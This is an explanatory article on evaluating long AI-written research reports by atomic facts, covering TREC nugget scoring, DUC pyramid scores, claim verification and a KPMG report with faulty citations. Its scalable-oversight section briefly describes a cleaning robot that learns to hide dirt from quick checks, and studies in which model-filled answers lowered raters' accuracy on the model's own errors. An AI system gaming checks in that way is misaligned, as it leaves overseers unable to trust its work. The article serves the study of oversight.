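# Checking long AI research reports by breaking them into atomic facts

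## What it means to check a report fact by fact

An AI research report is a long text with citations, written by an AI agent, which is a language model that can search for sources and read them without a person directing each step. Checking such a report fact by fact means answering many small yes-or-no questions instead of judging the whole report at once, such as whether it contains a fact that a good answer needs, or whether a source supports one of its statements. Researchers developed the method in the early 2000s to evaluate programs that summarised news and answered questions, and others have since adapted it to AI reports.

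Length is the main difficulty. A 5,000-word report with twenty-word sentences has about 250 sentences, many of which state more than one fact. At three minutes a sentence, a full check takes twelve and a half hours. A checker can't safely skip the well-written sentences, because a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. In *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024) assess whether a report contains the required information, expresses it accurately and cites it properly, and they leave readability to a separate test.

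### The KPMG report

In October 2025, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on customer service with case studies of companies and their AI agents. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked all 45 of the KPMG report's citations. Five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had a reworded title or a false detail such as a wrong author, and the remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

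GPTZero sells a tool for finding such citations, so its count calls for some caution. But The Decoder reports in *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* that the Financial Times verified the errors, and that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed the passages about themselves. KPMG withdrew the report. It promised an investigation and told the Financial Times that it expects its people to validate content and verify sources, according to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI*. Nobody has confirmed how much of the text AI produced, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

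GPTZero also checked whether the sources it could trace supported the passages that cited them, and the results did not always match its verdicts on the citations themselves. Of the five accurate citations, one fully supported its passage, two partly supported theirs, and two did not. The investigators labelled 16 citations hallucinations because the title, author or date looked like a language model's invention, but six of these led to a page that supported the passage. So a program that tests only whether references exist would have cleared the passage on UBS, whose source is a real article that does not describe any AI agents, and flagged the passage on Škoda's voice assistant, which its source supports. It also could not have tested the claim that the airline Emirates has a chatbot that can change passengers' flights, because that passage had no footnote. The "chatbot" is a robot assistant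 that cannot change flights.

Other firms have had similar trouble. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, reported invented sources in PwC's Middle East publications in July. Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reported that in November GPTZero flagged 31 citations across three papers linked to Accenture. The company blamed human error for the mistakes in one of the papers and said it had found no evidence that AI caused them.

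### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI work that is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the user would inspect the office for a few hours and then report how satisfied they are. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the trainers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot may learn to hide the dirt.

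In that version of the problem, the user could judge the office perfectly well with enough time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) later described a harder version, in which people supervise systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task requires, so more time might not help. A long report raises only the problem of time if the reader knows the subject, and both problems otherwise.

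One of the main proposals is to split the judgement into smaller ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) traces the idea to 2018 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues and points to an early success in 2021, when OpenAI researchers had a model summarise short passages of a book and then summarise the summaries. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the principle as dividing a task until a person can reliably oversee each part. Reports look well suited to this because a checker needs only a sentence and its source to decide whether the source supports the sentence. Several checkers can share the work, and anyone who doubts a verdict can repeat the check.

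*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt this approach, though it discusses a related task, the assessment of safety research done by AI. First, splitting helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and experts still disagree about some parts. In a report, they may disagree about whether a fact is important enough to be required. Second, the verdicts are hard to combine because errors are often correlated. If ten statements in a report rest on one faulty press release, they are all wrong together, and counting them as ten independent successes gives far too much confidence in the report.

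Experiments on whether AI help improves human judgement have had mixed results. Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable chat assistant and five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. On this task and a set of exam questions, people using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The samples were small, with four people and 100 questions for each task.

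Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested splitting itself in a much larger study, with 416 raters and 3,957 items. A model divided each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident of and left the rest to the rater. Accuracy, by majority or plurality vote of three raters, rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the items that the model got wrong when working alone, which are the ones where an overseer is needed, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was observational and cannot separate the effect of splitting from that of the suggested answers. On one dataset the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers. The figures give some reason to hide a model's verdict until the person has reached one, but this still needs to be tested.

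### Two directions of checking

A checker can start from a list of facts that the report should contain and look for each of them in the text. Or the checker can start from the text, list what it states, and test each statement against the sources. Suppose that a town council asks what it would take to reopen a footbridge, and an agent returns this (invented) report:

> An inspection in March 2025 found corrosion in the support cables of the Elmford footbridge. Repairs would cost £400,000 and take five months. About 900 people a day crossed the bridge before it closed. It opened in 1968.

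An engineer who knows the case has written down four facts that any good answer needs. The table lists them beside the five facts in the report.

| Fact | Required? | In the report? | Borne out by the sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspection found corrosion in the cables | yes | yes | yes |
| Repairs would cost £400,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Repairs would take five months | yes | yes | yes |
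| The river has undermined one of the piers | yes | no | yes |
| About 900 people a day crossed the bridge | no | yes | no, the count was 90 |
| The bridge opened in 1968 | no | yes | yes |

A checker who goes through the required facts will find that the report leaves out the pier, which could ruin the whole plan. They won't find that the foot traffic figure of 900 is wrong, because none of those facts is a figure for foot traffic. Checking the report's own statements catches that error but misses the pier, because the agent wrote nothing about it to check.

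Marking by required facts alone also treats a falsehood exactly like a harmless extra, as Mayfield and colleagues point out. The wrong traffic figure and the correct opening date both match nothing on the engineer's list, so they have the same effect on the mark. The framework Mayfield and colleagues propose therefore checks both whether the report contains the required facts and whether its sentences accurately reflect their citations. They advise against penalising an accurately cited sentence merely because it matches nothing on the list. They consider the list an opinion about what matters, and another expert might have included the opening date.

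### Nuggets, summary content units and claims

Much of the vocabulary comes from two series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each year since 1992, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has given research groups a shared set of documents and questions and judged what their search systems return. From 2001 to 2007, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) did the same for automatic summaries.

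A *nugget* is a fact that a good answer should contain, phrased so that an assessor can judge, yes or no, whether a text contains it. The engineer's four facts are nuggets, and together they form the *answer key* for the council's question. Mayfield and colleagues write each nugget as a question, such as "What is wrong with the piers?", with a list of acceptable answers.

A *summary content unit* (SCU) is a piece of meaning, at most a clause long, that researchers find by comparing several human summaries of the same sources. If four people summarised the inspection file and three of them mentioned the undermined pier, in whatever words, that would be an SCU with a weight of three. People in the field often call SCUs nuggets too, but an assessor decides that a nugget matters, while an SCU comes from what several writers chose to include.

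A *claim* is a single checkable statement extracted from the report under review. The Elmford report has four sentences and five claims, because its second sentence states both a cost and a duration. Unlike nuggets and SCUs, which exist regardless of what the agent writes, claims come from the agent's own report, and some of them will be false.

A claim has *support* when a source backs it up, whether or not the claim is true. The KPMG report stated that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, and credited the figure only to "KPMG research". GPTZero found 71% for what looks like the same statistic in another KPMG publication from the same month. The difference may have an innocent explanation. But the trade press had repeated the 55%, so a later report could cite one of those articles accurately and have full support for a doubtful number.

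### Recall, precision and two measures of agreement

*Recall* is the share of the required facts that the report contains. The Elmford report has three of four, so its recall is 0.75. *Precision* is the share of the report's claims that have support. Four of its five claims do, so its precision is 0.8. Neither figure means much alone, because a report with only the Elmford report's first sentence would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25.

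*Kendall's tau* measures how far two rankings agree. Researchers use it to find out whether a cheap automatic method puts systems in the same order as human assessors do. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs they put in opposite orders ($D$), and, if there are no ties, compute

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

If the assessors rank four systems A, B, C, D and the program ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and differ on one. Tau is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1. A high tau supports using the program to choose between systems, but it is weaker evidence that the program can judge a single report, because a program can rank systems correctly on average and still misjudge many individual reports.

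*Krippendorff's alpha* measures how far annotators agree, corrected for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the rate of disagreement observed and $D_e$ the rate that chance would produce. Suppose that two assessors each give ten yes-or-no verdicts and differ on two, so that $D_o$ is 0.2. If half of the twenty verdicts are yes, two verdicts drawn at random differ with a probability of 0.53, and alpha is about 0.62. If eighteen of the twenty are yes, two random verdicts differ with a probability of only 0.19, and alpha is about −0.06. The assessors agree on 80% of the items in both cases. In the lopsided case they would have done about as well by chance, which is why a bare percentage of agreement can flatter a method.

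### The procedure

A full check that works in both directions has seven steps.

1. **Write the answer key.** An assessor lists the nuggets for the question. Mayfield and colleagues want a person to create this material, since a key written by a model may favour reports from similar models.
2. **Weight it.** The undermined pier matters more than the length of the repairs. TREC's assessors graded nuggets as vital or okay, while the pyramid method counts how many human summaries contain each fact.
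3. **Match it.** For each nugget, an assessor or a model decides whether the report contains it. This gives recall.
4. **Split the report into claims.** Each claim has to make sense outside its passage, so "it opened in 1968" becomes "the Elmford footbridge opened in 1968".
5. **Verify the claims.** A person or a model compares each one with the evidence. This gives precision.
6. **Look for what both lists miss.** If the £400,000 estimate dates from before a steep rise in steel prices, the nugget matches and the claim has support, and the council still budgets too little.
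7. **Decide what a person must check.** Human hours are the scarce resource, so someone has to choose which verdicts to leave to a model and which to send to a human reader.

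## Writing the list of facts a good answer must contain

TREC began evaluating question answering systems in 1999 with questions such as "How many calories are there in a Big Mac?", whose answers assessors could mark right or wrong. But a response to "Who is Colin Powell?" may contain only half of what the reader needs, so the assessor needs a way to decide how much partial credit to give. NIST solved this by listing the facts that a good answer needs and checking the response for each one.

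### The definitions pilot

Ellen Voorhees (2003), in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, described NIST's first trial of the method, a pilot for a research programme sponsored by the US Department of Defense. NIST's assessors searched a collection of news articles for suitable subjects, wrote 25 questions beginning "Who is" or "What is", and wrote their own definition of a paragraph or two for each. Six contractors submitted eight runs, each giving a list of text fragments for every question, with the most important first. The lists could be any length, but the contractors knew that irrelevant material would lower their scores.

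Two assessors, the author of the question and a colleague, judged every response independently. In the first round they gave each response a mark out of ten for content and another for organisation. A high content mark meant that the response had most of the information it should have and little that was misleading. The organisation marks varied because the assessors understood the scale differently. For example, they used different default marks for a response with only one entry.

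In the second round, each assessor listed the nuggets for the question and marked where they appeared in each response. The eight systems' scores put them in nearly the same order whichever assessor judged them, and NIST adopted the method for the TREC question answering track in 2003. That year's track had 50 definition questions, which came from search logs donated by Microsoft and AOL, according to NIST's *TREC 2003 QA Data*.

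### What the assessor does

Voorhees describes the procedure, unchanged since 2003, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*. The assessor starts with a single list of everything the competing systems returned for a question, along with notes from the research done to write the question. NIST removes the run names so the assessor doesn't know which system produced which answer.

The assessor writes the nuggets from this material. Each has to pass the yes-or-no test, but it can be any length and need not be a full sentence. *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) reproduces the answer key for "What is the Cassini space probe?", which has sixteen nuggets. One is just "seven year journey". Another includes both the oceans of hydrocarbons that the probe might find on Saturn's moon Titan and frozen methane or water.

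Next the assessor labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, and "okay" otherwise. Half of the Cassini nuggets were vital, including the length of the journey. The involvement of the European Space Agency was only okay. Assessors often disagree about which nuggets are vital, and later researchers counted the verdicts of several people instead of relying on one.

Finally, the assessor goes through the responses and marks the nuggets in each. A response doesn't have to use the nugget's exact wording. A sentence can contain several nuggets, and a nugget that appears twice in a response counts only once. One system returned a news sentence about the fuel that would power Cassini's seven-year journey, and the assessor found two nuggets in it: the journey and the 32 kilograms of plutonium.

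Voorhees illustrates the marking with the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?". The assessor listed six concepts about the actor, who was paralysed in a riding accident. One system returned five fragments: "Actor", a phrase about his fall from a horse, "the name attraction", a mention of his role in a remake of *Rear Window*, and a phrase about his accident and his work as "a spokesman for the cause".

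| Concept | Grade | In the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | vital | yes |
| Accident | vital | yes |
| Treatment or therapy | vital | no |
| Spinal cord injury activist | okay | yes |
| Wrote an autobiography | okay | no |
| Human embryo research activist | okay | no |

### The score

Let $r$ be the number of vital nuggets in the response, $V$ the number of vital nuggets in the key, $a$ the number of okay nuggets in the response, and $l$ the response's length in characters, leaving out spaces. Recall depends only on the vital nuggets:

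$$R = \frac{r}{V}.$$

Each nugget found, vital or okay, earns the response an allowance of 100 characters:

$$\alpha = 100\,(r + a).$$

Precision is 1 if the response stays within its allowance. Beyond that it falls with length:

$$P = 1 - \frac{l - \alpha}{l} = \frac{\alpha}{l} \quad \text{if } l > \alpha.$$

The F-measure combines the two:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

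The number $\beta$ sets how much more recall matters than precision. NIST set it to 5 in the pilot and in 2003, and to 3 in 2004. A run's final score is its average score over all the questions.

An okay nugget therefore does not affect recall, but it adds 100 characters to the length allowance to cover the space it takes up. A missing vital nugget lowers recall, and text that matches nothing on the list uses up the allowance.

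The Reeve response contains two of the three vital concepts, so its recall is 2/3. It contains three concepts in all, which gives it an allowance of 300 characters. The version Voorhees prints is only about 170 characters long, so it gets full precision. The table shows what the score would have been if the system had returned the same three concepts in more text.

| Length in characters | Precision | F with β = 5 | F with β = 3 | F with β = 1 |
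|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 600 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

With a beta of 5, doubling the length barely lowers the score, and even a response ten times as long as its allowance keeps most of its score. If the extra text in the 600-character version happened to mention Reeve's treatment, recall would rise to 1, the allowance to 400 characters and the score to 0.98. A system that was unsure what to include therefore scored best by including everything.

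The 2003 results followed the same pattern. *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, 2004) reports that the best run scored 0.555, with answers averaging 2,059 characters. A crude baseline from the same team, which retrieved up to 1,000 sentences mentioning the subject and removed some of the repetition, scored 0.493, more than any other team's system. Hildebrandt and colleagues' own system scored 0.309 with answers averaging 620 characters, but with a beta of 1 it would have almost equalled the best run and clearly beaten the baseline.

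Voorhees called the value of 5 arbitrary. It reflected how much weight assessors gave to content in the pilot's first round, and how crudely length measures precision. NIST later decided it favoured recall too heavily and lowered it to 3. Hildebrandt and colleagues argue that no value is right for everyone, because a student writing a term paper wants more material than someone reading on a small handheld device.

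### Why length stood in for precision

Before the pilot, NIST tried measuring precision by dividing the number of correct concepts in a response by the total number of concepts in it, but the assessors found listing every concept too difficult to be workable. Voorhees gives the example of a fragment about *Rear Window*, "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". One assessor might count a single concept, that Reeve is in the film. Another might add that the film is a remake, that ABC is broadcasting it and that it is on this Sunday, so the denominator would depend on who did the counting.

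Recall couldn't serve as the whole score, because a system could get full marks on every question by returning the entire document collection. NIST therefore added a penalty for length, which it borrowed from the evaluation of summaries, reasoning that people prefer the shorter of two definitions with the same concepts. Anyone who counts the characters also gets the same answer. The assessors could not split a text into its separate statements, but this is now a standard step in checking AI reports, and a language model usually does it.

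### Errors outside the key

Length measures how much a response adds to the required facts, regardless of whether the additions are true. The Reeve response has about 130 characters to spare, so the system could have added the false claim that Reeve was born in Norway without changing its score.

In the pilot's first round, misleading information lowered the content mark, but the later nugget score had no such penalty. For short factual answers, TREC's assessors continued to check the evidence, and they had a separate verdict for a right answer that the cited document did not support. Systems also had to name a document for each part of a definition, but the scoring procedure that Voorhees describes for definitions has no equivalent verdict. It measures which of the listed facts are missing and how long the response is.

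This was a smaller problem in 2003 than it is now. Most systems copied passages from news articles, so they seldom made up facts, though they could pick a passage about the wrong subject. When the question was "What is the Hague?", Hildebrandt and colleagues' program dropped "the", searched for "Hague" and returned material about a British politician as well as the Dutch city. The formula penalized the material about the politician only for its length. A language model writes its own sentences and can get the facts wrong even when it has found the right articles.

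One partial remedy is to put errors on the list. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), a human assessor writes "must-have" and "should-have" nuggets, and "avoid" nuggets for information that is wrong or off-topic. A response loses marks if it contains an "avoid" nugget. This works for errors the assessor can foresee, such as a common misconception or an outdated figure. To list the error in the Elmford report, the engineer would have needed to guess that the agent would turn 90 daily users of the footbridge into 900.

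### Choices in writing a key by hand

Writing a key takes a lot of work. According to *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), assessors have to become familiar with a new topic, read the documents and condense the most important information into clear statements or questions. Most benchmarks still rely on people for this, although models can now draft keys.

An assessor first has to know who the report is for, because that determines which facts are important. The TREC question answering track assumed an average reader of US newspapers who had come across an unfamiliar name. RAGTIME, a TREC evaluation of reports written from news in several languages, describes the reader in more detail, with a paragraph in each request about the person asking (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). Eleven of its fifty problems came with two different backgrounds for the person asking,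 so the same problem could need two different lists of required facts.

The assessor then needs sources for the facts. Pooled answers are convenient when dozens of systems have answered the same question, but Hildebrandt and colleagues point out that the key may omit facts that no system found. The assessor can also overlook facts that systems did find. The key for "What are fractals?" left out the fact that simple formulas can describe fractals, even though the Hildebrandt team's program had returned it. Someone checking a single AI report has no pool. If they write the key after reading the report, they are likely to include what the agent found and overlook what it missed, so it is safer to write the key first.

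Nuggets can also come from the documents. In *A Nugget-based Test Collection Construction Paradigm*, assessors extracted nuggets from each relevant document in a sample. Mayfield and colleagues suggest that an assessor can also start by listing what a report should include, then search for documents that contain it. They add that writing a model report first and taking the nuggets from it may help.

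*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST's assessors did this for NeuCLIR, the predecessor of RAGTIME. They wrote an example report, listed the questions that any good report would have to answer, and later revised the questions so that each covered one thing. While marking the submitted reports, they still found facts that were crucial to the request and supported by the cited documents but missing from the list. There were between 0.55 and 1.89 of these per report, depending on the language of the documents, compared with about 14 questions on each list. A report gets no credit for including a fact that the list lacks.

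Deciding how much to put in each nugget takes judgement. If a nugget combines two facts, the assessor has no good way to mark a response that contains only one. The 2003 key for the activist Al Sharpton included "Harlem civil rights leader", and an assessor rejected "New York civil rights activist" as a match. Separate nuggets for the civil rights work and for Harlem might have allowed partial credit. Hildebrandt and colleagues also found the opposite fault, where several nuggets repeat one fact. The key for "What is TB?" listed a highly infectious lung disease, a contagious respiratory disease and a common communicable disease as three nuggets, so one fact could count three times.

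Splitting also changes how much each fact counts toward the recall score. In the Elmford key, the cost and duration of the repairs are separate nuggets, so together they make up half of the score, while the undermined pier makes up a quarter. If the engineer had combined cost and duration into one nugget, the pier would make up a third.

TREC's keys were short, averaging 8.3 nuggets per question in 2003, 9.1 in 2004 and 10.1 in 2005, of which about four were vital (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006, *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*). With four vital nuggets, a single doubtful match changes recall by 25 percentage points. Longer keys make the score less sensitive to any one verdict, but they take longer to write and apply. At RAGTIME, assessors compared 24,399 report sentences with keys averaging 16 questions, or roughly 390,000 sentence-question pairs.

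The key also has to suit the length of the report. RAGTIME's shorter reports had a limit of 2,000 characters, which leaves 125 characters for each of 16 questions. In an earlier dry run, a model turned the passages that assessors highlighted into an average of 146 questions per request, and a report answering them all would have had about 14 characters for each. Lawrie and colleagues also used the hand-written keys for reports of up to 10,000 characters. A longer report has more room for the required facts but can contain much more text that the key does not cover.

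Finally, the assessor has to choose whether to write each nugget as a statement or a question. Early TREC nuggets were notes that assessors wrote for themselves, and Lin and Demner-Fushman found entries such as "Purchasing 28 wud cost NZ $346 million (US)". The person who wrote that note can understand it, but another assessor or a program needs a nugget that makes sense without the writer's memory of the topic.

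Mayfield and colleagues chose questions partly because they should be easier to mark automatically. In their example, a reporter wants to know how the films *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* competed for the highest box office takings. For the date when *Avatar* regained first place, the key accepts "2021", "March 2021" and "March 13, 2021". It includes the exact date because, if a key gave only "June", a marker couldn't tell a correct "26 June" from an incorrect "12 June".

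Questions also let the assessor record some errors. Suppose an agent writes that repairing the Elmford footbridge would cost £200,000. An assessor looking for the statement "Repairs would cost £400,000" can record only that the nugget is missing, but one looking for an answer to "How much would repairs cost?" can record that the answer is wrong. This matters because a wrong answer may do the council more harm than none. Assessors also have to allow for correct answers that nobody listed, so NeuCLIR's assessors could mark a response as "other answer". The format works best for dates, costs and names. Mayfield and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suited to information that takes several sentences to express, such as how the damage to the pier affects the order and cost of the other repairs.

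## Weighting facts by how many people include them

A TREC answer key contained the facts that one assessor considered important. Until 2004, DUC also relied on one person's choices. NIST collected several human summaries of the same news articles, picked one as the model, and had judges mark automatic summaries by how much of the model's content they covered. Choosing a different model would have changed the marks. The pyramid method uses all of the human summaries and gives each fact a weight equal to the number of summaries that include it.

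### How much human summaries differ

In *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003), van Halteren and Teufel studied 50 summaries of a BBC report on the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. The report had about 600 words and each summary about 100. They split the summaries into 256 "factoids", small units of information similar to SCUs. Only 19 factoids appeared in at least half of the summaries. The three that appeared in all 50 convey only that Fortuyn was murdered.

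Next they ranked the whole set of summaries against a single summary, repeated this with other summaries, and compared the rankings. The correlation between two such rankings averaged 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For one pair it was −0.51, so summaries that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other. Forty of the writers were Dutch students working in English. The ten more experienced writers gave steadier results, but even ten of their summaries were too few for a stable ranking.

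Human summaries also scored poorly under this system at DUC. Nenkova and Passonneau report in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* that some scored as low as 0.1 out of 1 in 2003, while some machine summaries scored as high as 0.5.

### From summaries to a pyramid

In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) show how an annotator identifies SCUs in six summaries of an industrial espionage case. The case began when Jose Ignacio Lopez, head of purchasing at a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, left for Volkswagen (VW). The annotator first looks for similar sentences across the summaries, then marks the words in each that express the same thing.

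| Summary | The move | Its date |
|---|---|---|
| A | "the hiring of Jose Ignacio Lopez, an employee of GM … by VW" | |
| B | "he left GM for VW" | |
| C | "He left GM for VW" | "in March 1993" |
| D | "recruitment of GM's … Jose Ignacio Lopez" | |
| E | "left his job … at General Motor's Opel … to become Volkswagen's … director" | "On March 16, 1993" |
| F | "Lopez … GM … moved to VW" | "In March 1993" |

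All six summaries mention the move, so that SCU has a weight of 6. Three give the date, so that SCU has a weight of 3. The annotator has to use some judgement. Summary D does not name VW in this sentence, but earlier sentences make clear who did the recruiting. Summary E gives the exact day, which the annotator considered close enough to "March 1993" to count as the same fact. The annotator splits anything that appears in only one summary into clauses, and each clause becomes an SCU of weight 1.

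Sorting the summary content units (SCUs) by weight produces the pyramid, with a few facts at the top that everyone included and many at the bottom that only one person included. This weighting treats all the writers as equally good at the task. It also measures how many people included a fact, not whether the fact is true. Of the 256 factoids in the Fortuyn summaries, 87 were not in the BBC report, including a false claim that the police arrested the suspect at the scene.

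Each SCU also counts separately, even if it depends on another. For example, the date of Lopez's move means little to a reader who doesn't know about the move. Van Halteren and Teufel recorded some such links, such as that "six shots" implies "multiple shots". Nenkova and Passonneau left them out and list this as a drawback of their method.

### The original and modified scores

A pyramid score compares the weight of the facts in a summary with the most that a summary of a given size could have. Let $n$ be the highest weight in the pyramid, $|T_i|$ the number of SCUs with weight $i$, and $D_i$ the number of those that the new summary contains. The summary's total weight is

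$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} i \, D_i.$$

An ideal summary with room for $X$ units takes the heaviest SCUs first and works downwards. If $j$ is the lowest weight it has to use, its total is

$$\mathrm{Max}(X) = \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} i\,|T_i| + j\left(X - \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} |T_i|\right).$$

Both pyramid scores divide $D$ by $\mathrm{Max}(X)$. In the original score, $X$ is the number of units in the summary under evaluation, including any that are not in the pyramid. In the modified score, $X$ is the average number of units in the human summaries.

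Suppose four engineers each summarise the file on the Elmford footbridge. All four mention the corrosion and the cost of repairs. Four other facts appear in three summaries each: the damaged pier, the length of the repairs, the date of the inspection and the closure of the bridge. Each engineer also includes one fact that nobody else does. The pyramid then has two SCUs of weight 4, four of weight 3 and four of weight 1, and the summaries average six SCUs.

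An agent's summary has four units: the corrosion (4), the length of the repairs (3), the date of the inspection (3) and the year the bridge opened, which none of the engineers mentioned (0). Its total weight is 10. The best possible four-unit summary has both units of weight 4 and two of weight 3, for a total of 14, so the original score is 10/14, or 0.71. The best six-unit summary has a total weight of 20, so the modified score is 10/20, or 0.5.

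There are six ways to choose two facts from the four with weight 3, so six different four-fact summaries would get full marks on the original score. Scoring against a single model summary would count only one selection as correct.

Extra material lowers the original score but doesn't affect the modified score. If the agent dropped the opening year, its original score would rise to 10/11, or 0.91. If it added two more facts from outside the pyramid, its original score would fall to 0.5. The modified score would stay at 0.5 in both cases. At DUC the word limit kept systems from padding their summaries, but an AI research report may have no such limit. As with TREC's nugget score, neither pyramid score depends on whether the extra material is true.

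DUC's organisers came to prefer the modified score, partly because it saves work. The original score requires someone to split the text that matches nothing in the pyramid into units and count them. DUC's annotators did this very inconsistently, and TREC's assessors had found a similar count unworkable.

### How many summaries are enough

Nenkova and Passonneau scored four human summaries of articles about a crisis at Philippine Airlines, first with a pyramid built from the other three summaries and then with one built from nine. The ranking reversed completely. The summary that ranked first with the smaller pyramid, at 0.76, ranked last with the larger one, at 0.52. It left out several facts, such as the airline's failed negotiations with Cathay Pacific, that had relatively low weights in the smaller pyramid but turned out to be popular in the larger one.

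Nenkova and colleagues tested how pyramid size affects scores, using three sets of about ten articles, each set with ten human summaries of 100 words. They scored pairs of summaries with pyramids built from one to eight model summaries and compared the results with those from a nine-model pyramid. They treated scores less than 0.06 apart as equal, because changing the annotator could shift a score by that much. They counted it as an error if a smaller pyramid showed a difference that the nine-model pyramid did not, missed one that it did show, or reversed the order of the two summaries. In a separate test, they ranked five summaries at a time and measured the correlation with the nine-model ranking.

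| Human summaries in the pyramid | Total error | Chance of reversing a real difference | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

They concluded that four or five summaries offer the best balance between effort and stability. The perfect correlation in the last row comes from only three pyramids. The test is also biased somewhat toward the larger pyramids, because the nine-model standard includes the summaries used to build them.

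Teufel and van Halteren, in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, concluded that 20 to 30 summaries were necessary. They disagree with Nenkova and colleagues mostly about how much stability to require. Teufel and van Halteren wanted an average rank correlation of 0.95 between scores from two different sets of model summaries, and they counted every change in rank. Nenkova and colleagues treat systems with small score differences as equal. In their example, six systems have scores running from 0.69 down to 0.64 with one pyramid and from 0.64 up to 0.69 with another. The rank correlation is −1, but they would call all six systems equal both times.

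The choice between these standards depends on what the scores are for. The quirks of individual model summaries tend to cancel out over many topics. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005* reports an earlier analysis which found that even rankings based on one model summary per topic were stable when averaged over many topics and assessors. Someone checking a single report can't average over topics. Teufel and van Halteren expected feedback on what an individual summary had left out to be reliable only with 20 to 30 model summaries.

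NIST's assessors needed about five hours to write each 250-word summary for DUC 2005. At that rate, even five summaries would take 25 hours, not counting the work of building the pyramid. A person who spent three minutes on each sentence could check a 5,000-word report in half that time. A pyramid therefore saves labour only if people use it to mark many reports on the same question.

### What happened with longer summaries

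DUC 2005 was the first large evaluation to use the pyramid method. *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005*, by Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues, describes twenty topics, each with nine human summaries of about 250 words. For each topic, seven of these summaries were used to build the pyramid, and the other two were scored alongside the summaries from 25 automatic systems.

The human summaries averaged 0.54 and 0.49 on the original score, and the best system averaged 0.25. On the modified score, the human summaries averaged 0.48 and 0.46, and the best system averaged 0.20. So the best systems did about half as well as people, or slightly worse. The people earned only about half of the possible marks, although they had the same instructions and sources as the writers of the model summaries. A competent person therefore scores roughly 0.5, and an overseer who treated that score as a failure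 would reject most human work.

For the modified scores, Passonneau and colleagues estimated the average number of SCUs in a human summary by dividing the number of distinct SCUs in each pyramid by seven, which gave 17. This is too low, because an SCU with a weight of 7 appears in all seven summaries and should count once for each. Counting every appearance gives an average of 32. Using 32 would lower everyone's modified score but would hardly affect the comparison between people and systems.

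Most of the facts in the pyramids came from only one person:

| Number of summaries containing the SCU | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of SCUs per topic | 73 | 21 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

On average, 60% of a topic's SCUs had a weight of 1, compared with 40% in eight pyramids built from the 100-word summaries of 2003. The share ranged from 44% to 81% across topics.

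One explanation is that writers use the first hundred words for the facts everyone considers essential and choose different facts after that. If so, a 5,000-word report would consist mostly of material that another expert would have left out, and a pyramid built from a few short summaries would give most of it little or no weight. The pyramid could still show whether the report contained the central facts.

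But other things besides length changed between 2003 and 2005. The 2003 writers summarised ten articles averaging 500 words, while the 2005 writers summarised about thirty averaging 720. The 2005 writers had two and a half times as much space for more than four times as much material, so they may have differed more because they had to leave out more. The annotators also followed somewhat different rules in the two years. NIST had tried to make the 2005 summaries more alike by giving the writers a specific question and telling them whether to be general or detailed. None of DUC's summaries from 2001 to 2006 exceeded 400 words, so applying the pattern to reports of several thousand words is a guess.

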